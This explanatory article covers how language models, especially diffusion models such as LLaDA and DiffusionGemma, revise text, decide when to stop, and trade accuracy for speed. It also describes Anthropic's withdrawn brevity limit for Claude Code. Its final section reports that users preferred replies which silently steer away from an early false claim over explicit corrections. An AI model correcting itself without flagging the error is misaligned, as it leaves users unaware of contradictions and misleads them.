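A model normally can't revise a frozen block, just as an autoregressive model can't revise text it has already written. But LLaDA2.1 has an optional setting that reopens earlier blocks after the model has written later ones. On ten benchmarks, this raised the larger version's average score from 70.7 to 72.7 but reduced the number of tokens it wrote per pass from 5.8 to 5.1.

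Like the models with a delete key, LLaDA2.1 was trained on mistakes unlike its own. It learned to edit by repairing random tokens, but Yao points out that its real errors are fluent and confident. It also makes too many corrections before short factual answers. Yao had a smaller version of the model write drafts, then trained it to recover the correct text from them. Accuracy generally improved, and the model made fewer edits.

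### Answer-first prompts and diffusion models

Diffusion models should suffer less from a prompt that asks for the answer first, because they can leave the answer blank while they write the reasoning below it. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, an earlier LLaDA model's score fell from 69.0% to 57.3%, a much smaller drop than Qwen's. The model first filled in the positions where it had the highest confidence. It completed the answer after about 10 of 256 steps for simple sums, but took about 203 for the hardest formula.

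This delay explains only part of the advantage. When Yu and colleagues made LLaDA write from left to right with the answer first, it still got 47.2% right, compared with Qwen's 29.4%. Letting it choose its own order added about ten points. Waiting also did not help with the hardest formula, where the model solved only 1 of 109 problems. Dream, a diffusion model built from an autoregressive one, was more sensitive to order than LLaDA. A developer free to choose the order would have got the best results from Qwen with the reasoning first.

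The order of JSON fields can still affect the accuracy of diffusion models. *DConstrain* (2026) tested two of these models on function-calling requests while software enforced the JSON format. Allowing any field order raised accuracy from 72.7% to 81.6% for LLaDA2.2 and from 37.3% to 81.6% for Google's DiffusionGemma. The fixed order had ruled out valid outputs to which the models assigned higher probability.

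### How diffusion models compare

Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) provides the clearest comparison, because DiffusionGemma started as an autoregressive model, Gemma 4, and can still write from left to right. The table also includes Mercury 2, a commercial diffusion model. All four columns show results with reasoning enabled.

| | DiffusionGemma | DiffusionGemma, left to right | Gemma 4 | Mercury 2 |
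|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 69.1% | 84.2% | 88.3% | 91.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 73.2% | 79.8% | 82.3% | 75.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 69.1% | 71.4% | 77.1% | 79.4% |
| Tokens per second | 1,479 | 204 | 303 | 600 |

DiffusionGemma is about five times as fast as Gemma 4 but less accurate on all three tests. It did better when it wrote from left to right with the same parameters, so the ability to revise did not make up for the accuracy it lost by writing in blocks. Mercury 2 beat Gemma 4 on two of the tests, which suggests that diffusion models are not inherently less accurate, though Mercury 2's size is unknown and the comparison may not be fair. The speeds also depend on hardware and on the number of simultaneous requests. At around 32 requests, Gemma 4 begins to produce more text in total than DiffusionGemma.

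Other results are also mixed. In its careful mode, the larger LLaDA2.1 averaged 73.5 on 33 benchmarks, while an autoregressive Qwen3 model with less than a third as many parameters averaged 73.1. According to *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026), NVIDIA reports that its Nemotron diffusion models generate text two to eight times as fast as comparable autoregressive models, at similar quality.

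These benchmarks score results, so they do not show whether diffusion models contradict themselves or pad their answers less often. DiffusionGemma can revise only within its current block of 256 tokens. If a mistake becomes apparent in a later block, the model has to retract it there or leave it uncorrected.

### Stopping when the tests pass

With code, software outside the model can check whether the answer is finished. Solovyeva and Castor (2026), in *Babbling Suppression*, describe a method that runs tests while the model is still writing. The name comes from their word for unneeded output, "babbling". The software repeatedly makes three checks:

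1. Does the text so far contain something that looks like a function?
2. Is the function valid code?
3. Does it pass all the tests?

If all three answers are yes, the software stops the model. Otherwise, the model continues until a function passes or until the model produces its end token or reaches a length limit.

Suppose the task is to write a Python function that squares a number, and the software checks the output after every line. The first line is an introductory sentence, so there is nothing to test. The second is `def square(x):`, which is not valid code without a body. The software records this fragment to avoid checking it again. The third line, `return x * x`, completes the function. The tests pass, so the software stops the model before it writes an explanation, usage examples or alternative versions.

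Solovyeva and Castor tried this with ten models of three to seven billion parameters and a limit of 1,000 tokens. These are some of the results:

| Model and tasks | Average tokens, before → after | Change in energy use |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, short Python tasks (MBPP) | 666 → 232 | −65% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, short Java tasks (HumanEval) | 608 → 242 | −62% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, short Java tasks (HumanEval) | 476 → 231 | −45% |
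| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, short Python tasks (HumanEval) | 120 → 118 | +8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, harder Java tasks (APPS) | 181 → 181 | +10% |

Energy use fell in 29 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark, and accuracy did not change significantly. The method saves little energy when a model is already concise, and almost none when it rarely finds a solution. On the APPS tasks, the models solved between 1% and 20% of the problems, so the software usually did not stop them. The checks raised the energy used per token by up to 24%.

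The largest savings come partly from models that did not stop on their own. One model averaged 1,000 tokens on the short MBPP tasks, which was the limit, so every reply must have reached it. A higher limit would have made the savings look larger. The figures also cover only the graphics processor, so they leave out the tests, which ran on the main processor.

The method depends on how complete its tests are. If the tests for the `average` function include an empty list, the software stops the model after the corrected version, and the user never sees the summary that contradicts the correction. If the tests don't include an empty list, the software stops the model after the first version, and the user gets the wrong code without the correction.

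Because the software runs the tests itself, it could in principle also stop an agent that has solved a problem without checking its solution, as Gemma did in 43 of the runs Wu and colleagues studied. But Solovyeva and Castor tested single functions, not agents that work over many turns.

### Stopping when the model is confident

Most questions do not come with tests, so another option is to use the model's own probabilities. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* describes a rule for deciding when a block needs no more passes. It uses *entropy*, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens:

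$$e^i = -\sum_v p^i(v)\,\log p^i(v)$$

The model stops revising a block when the average entropy over its positions is at most 0.005 and its most probable tokens have not changed since the previous pass. If every position had only two possible tokens, the likelier one would typically need a probability above 99.9% to meet the entropy limit. The software allows up to 48 passes per block, but the model averages about 12, which makes it roughly four times as fast as using all 48, with no reported loss of quality.

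High confidence can also be a sign of failure. An earlier version of DiffusionGemma sometimes repeated the same tokens in a loop. Because a loop is easy to predict, entropy dropped sharply and the rule accepted the repetitive text as finished. Later training removed these loops and made responses about half as long.

This rule decides when a block is finished, but the answer still ends with an end token. Solovyeva and Castor describe a 2024 system, CodeFast, that is closer to solving the problem of when to end the answer. It uses a small trained model to predict when the rest of a code answer will be unnecessary. It made generation 34% to 452% faster while preserving the quality of the code. Unlike a test-based method, it needs retraining for each new model and for different tasks and programming languages.

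Zhou and colleagues weigh a reasoning model's confidence in its current answer against the possibility that continuing would lead to a better one.

Fixed token limits don't depend on this comparison. *Inference for Reasoning Models* reports that a Qwen model's early score was an implausibly low 27% because its reasoning had been cut off.

### Anthropic's length limit

The simplest way to get shorter answers is to ask for them, but Anthropic's experience shows that this can do harm. The company found that Claude Opus 4.7 was more verbose than its predecessor, so on April 16, 2026, it added a line to the standing instructions for Claude Code, its coding agent. The line limited the text between tool calls, such as running a command, to 25 words, and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail.

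According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. After users complained about quality, the company ran a wider set of tests with individual lines of the instructions removed. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the limit on April 20.

The drop is small and comes from one evaluation. Anthropic says the limit hurt performance in combination with other changes to the instructions, and does not report how many tokens it saved. Still, the case shows that a brevity instruction can pass ordinary tests and do harm elsewhere. Text between tool calls is part of the prefix for the agent's next step, even if it looks like padding to a user, so a strict limit may have removed useful working. The instruction to remove redundancy that Hu and colleagues tried on hardware answers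 had a similar effect.

Two other changes that spring affected the model's reasoning. On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long waits made the program seem frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits on most tasks. But users found the model less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the decision on April 7.

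The other change was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it deleted old reasoning on every later turn, sometimes while Claude was still using a tool. Claude became forgetful and repetitive because it no longer had the reasoning behind its earlier choices.

### Turning the reasoning trace off

Switching off the reasoning trace saves far more tokens than most instructions could, and whether it is worthwhile depends on the task. The DiffusionGemma report gives results with and without it:

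| Test | Score with trace | Score without | Tokens with trace | Tokens without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.3% | 95.8% | 883 | 298 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 94.5% | 92.7% | 1,174 | 305 |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 69.1% | 50.8% | 6,445 | 1,309 |
| MMMU-Pro (exam questions with images) | 54.3% | 66.0% | 3,178 | 472 |

On school mathematics, the reasoning trace took two thirds of the tokens and raised the score by half a percentage point. On competition problems it raised the score by 18 points, even though DiffusionGemma can revise its text as it writes, so editing within a block does not replace reasoning first. The trace lowered the score on questions with images, as in the HALDETECT task, but this may be a weakness of DiffusionGemma, since Gemma 4 did slightly better on them with a trace.

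### Committing early for speed

Sometimes a quick start matters more than the ability to revise. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses*, designed a system for devices such as smartwatches, which are too weak to run an ordinary language model. A tiny model on the device, with 8 to 30 million parameters, writes the first four to eight words of the reply. A large model on a remote server continues from there, mid-sentence if necessary.

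On a small test computer, the tiny model produced its first four words in 55 milliseconds, while a reply from a server can take from 0.2 to more than 5 seconds to begin. Adults read about four words per second, so an eight-word opening covers roughly two seconds of waiting. The user sees the opening immediately, so the large model can't change it.

Longer openings needed correction more often. The large model had to correct 3.7% of four-word openings, 8.4% of eight-word openings and 16.4% of sixteen-word openings. Cheng and colleagues let it do so by writing "Correction:" and stating the error, moving smoothly to the right answer without flagging the error, or turning the mistake into a joke.

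Fifteen people compared replies written entirely by the large model to shared replies, in which the tiny model wrote the first eight words and the large model wrote the rest. They saw no difference in 49% of cases, preferred the shared reply in 28% and preferred the large model's own in 23%. Of the three kinds of repair, they ranked the smooth change of direction highest and the explicit correction lowest.

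That preference is a problem when the opening makes a false claim. Readers can see the error if the reply corrects it explicitly, but a smooth change of direction can leave the reply contradicting itself. Cheng and colleagues recommend explicit corrections where accuracy matters most. Over 90% of the real user prompts they collected asked for advice or explanations, and replies to many of these can open with a few harmless words. A yes-or-no question allows fewer safe openings.
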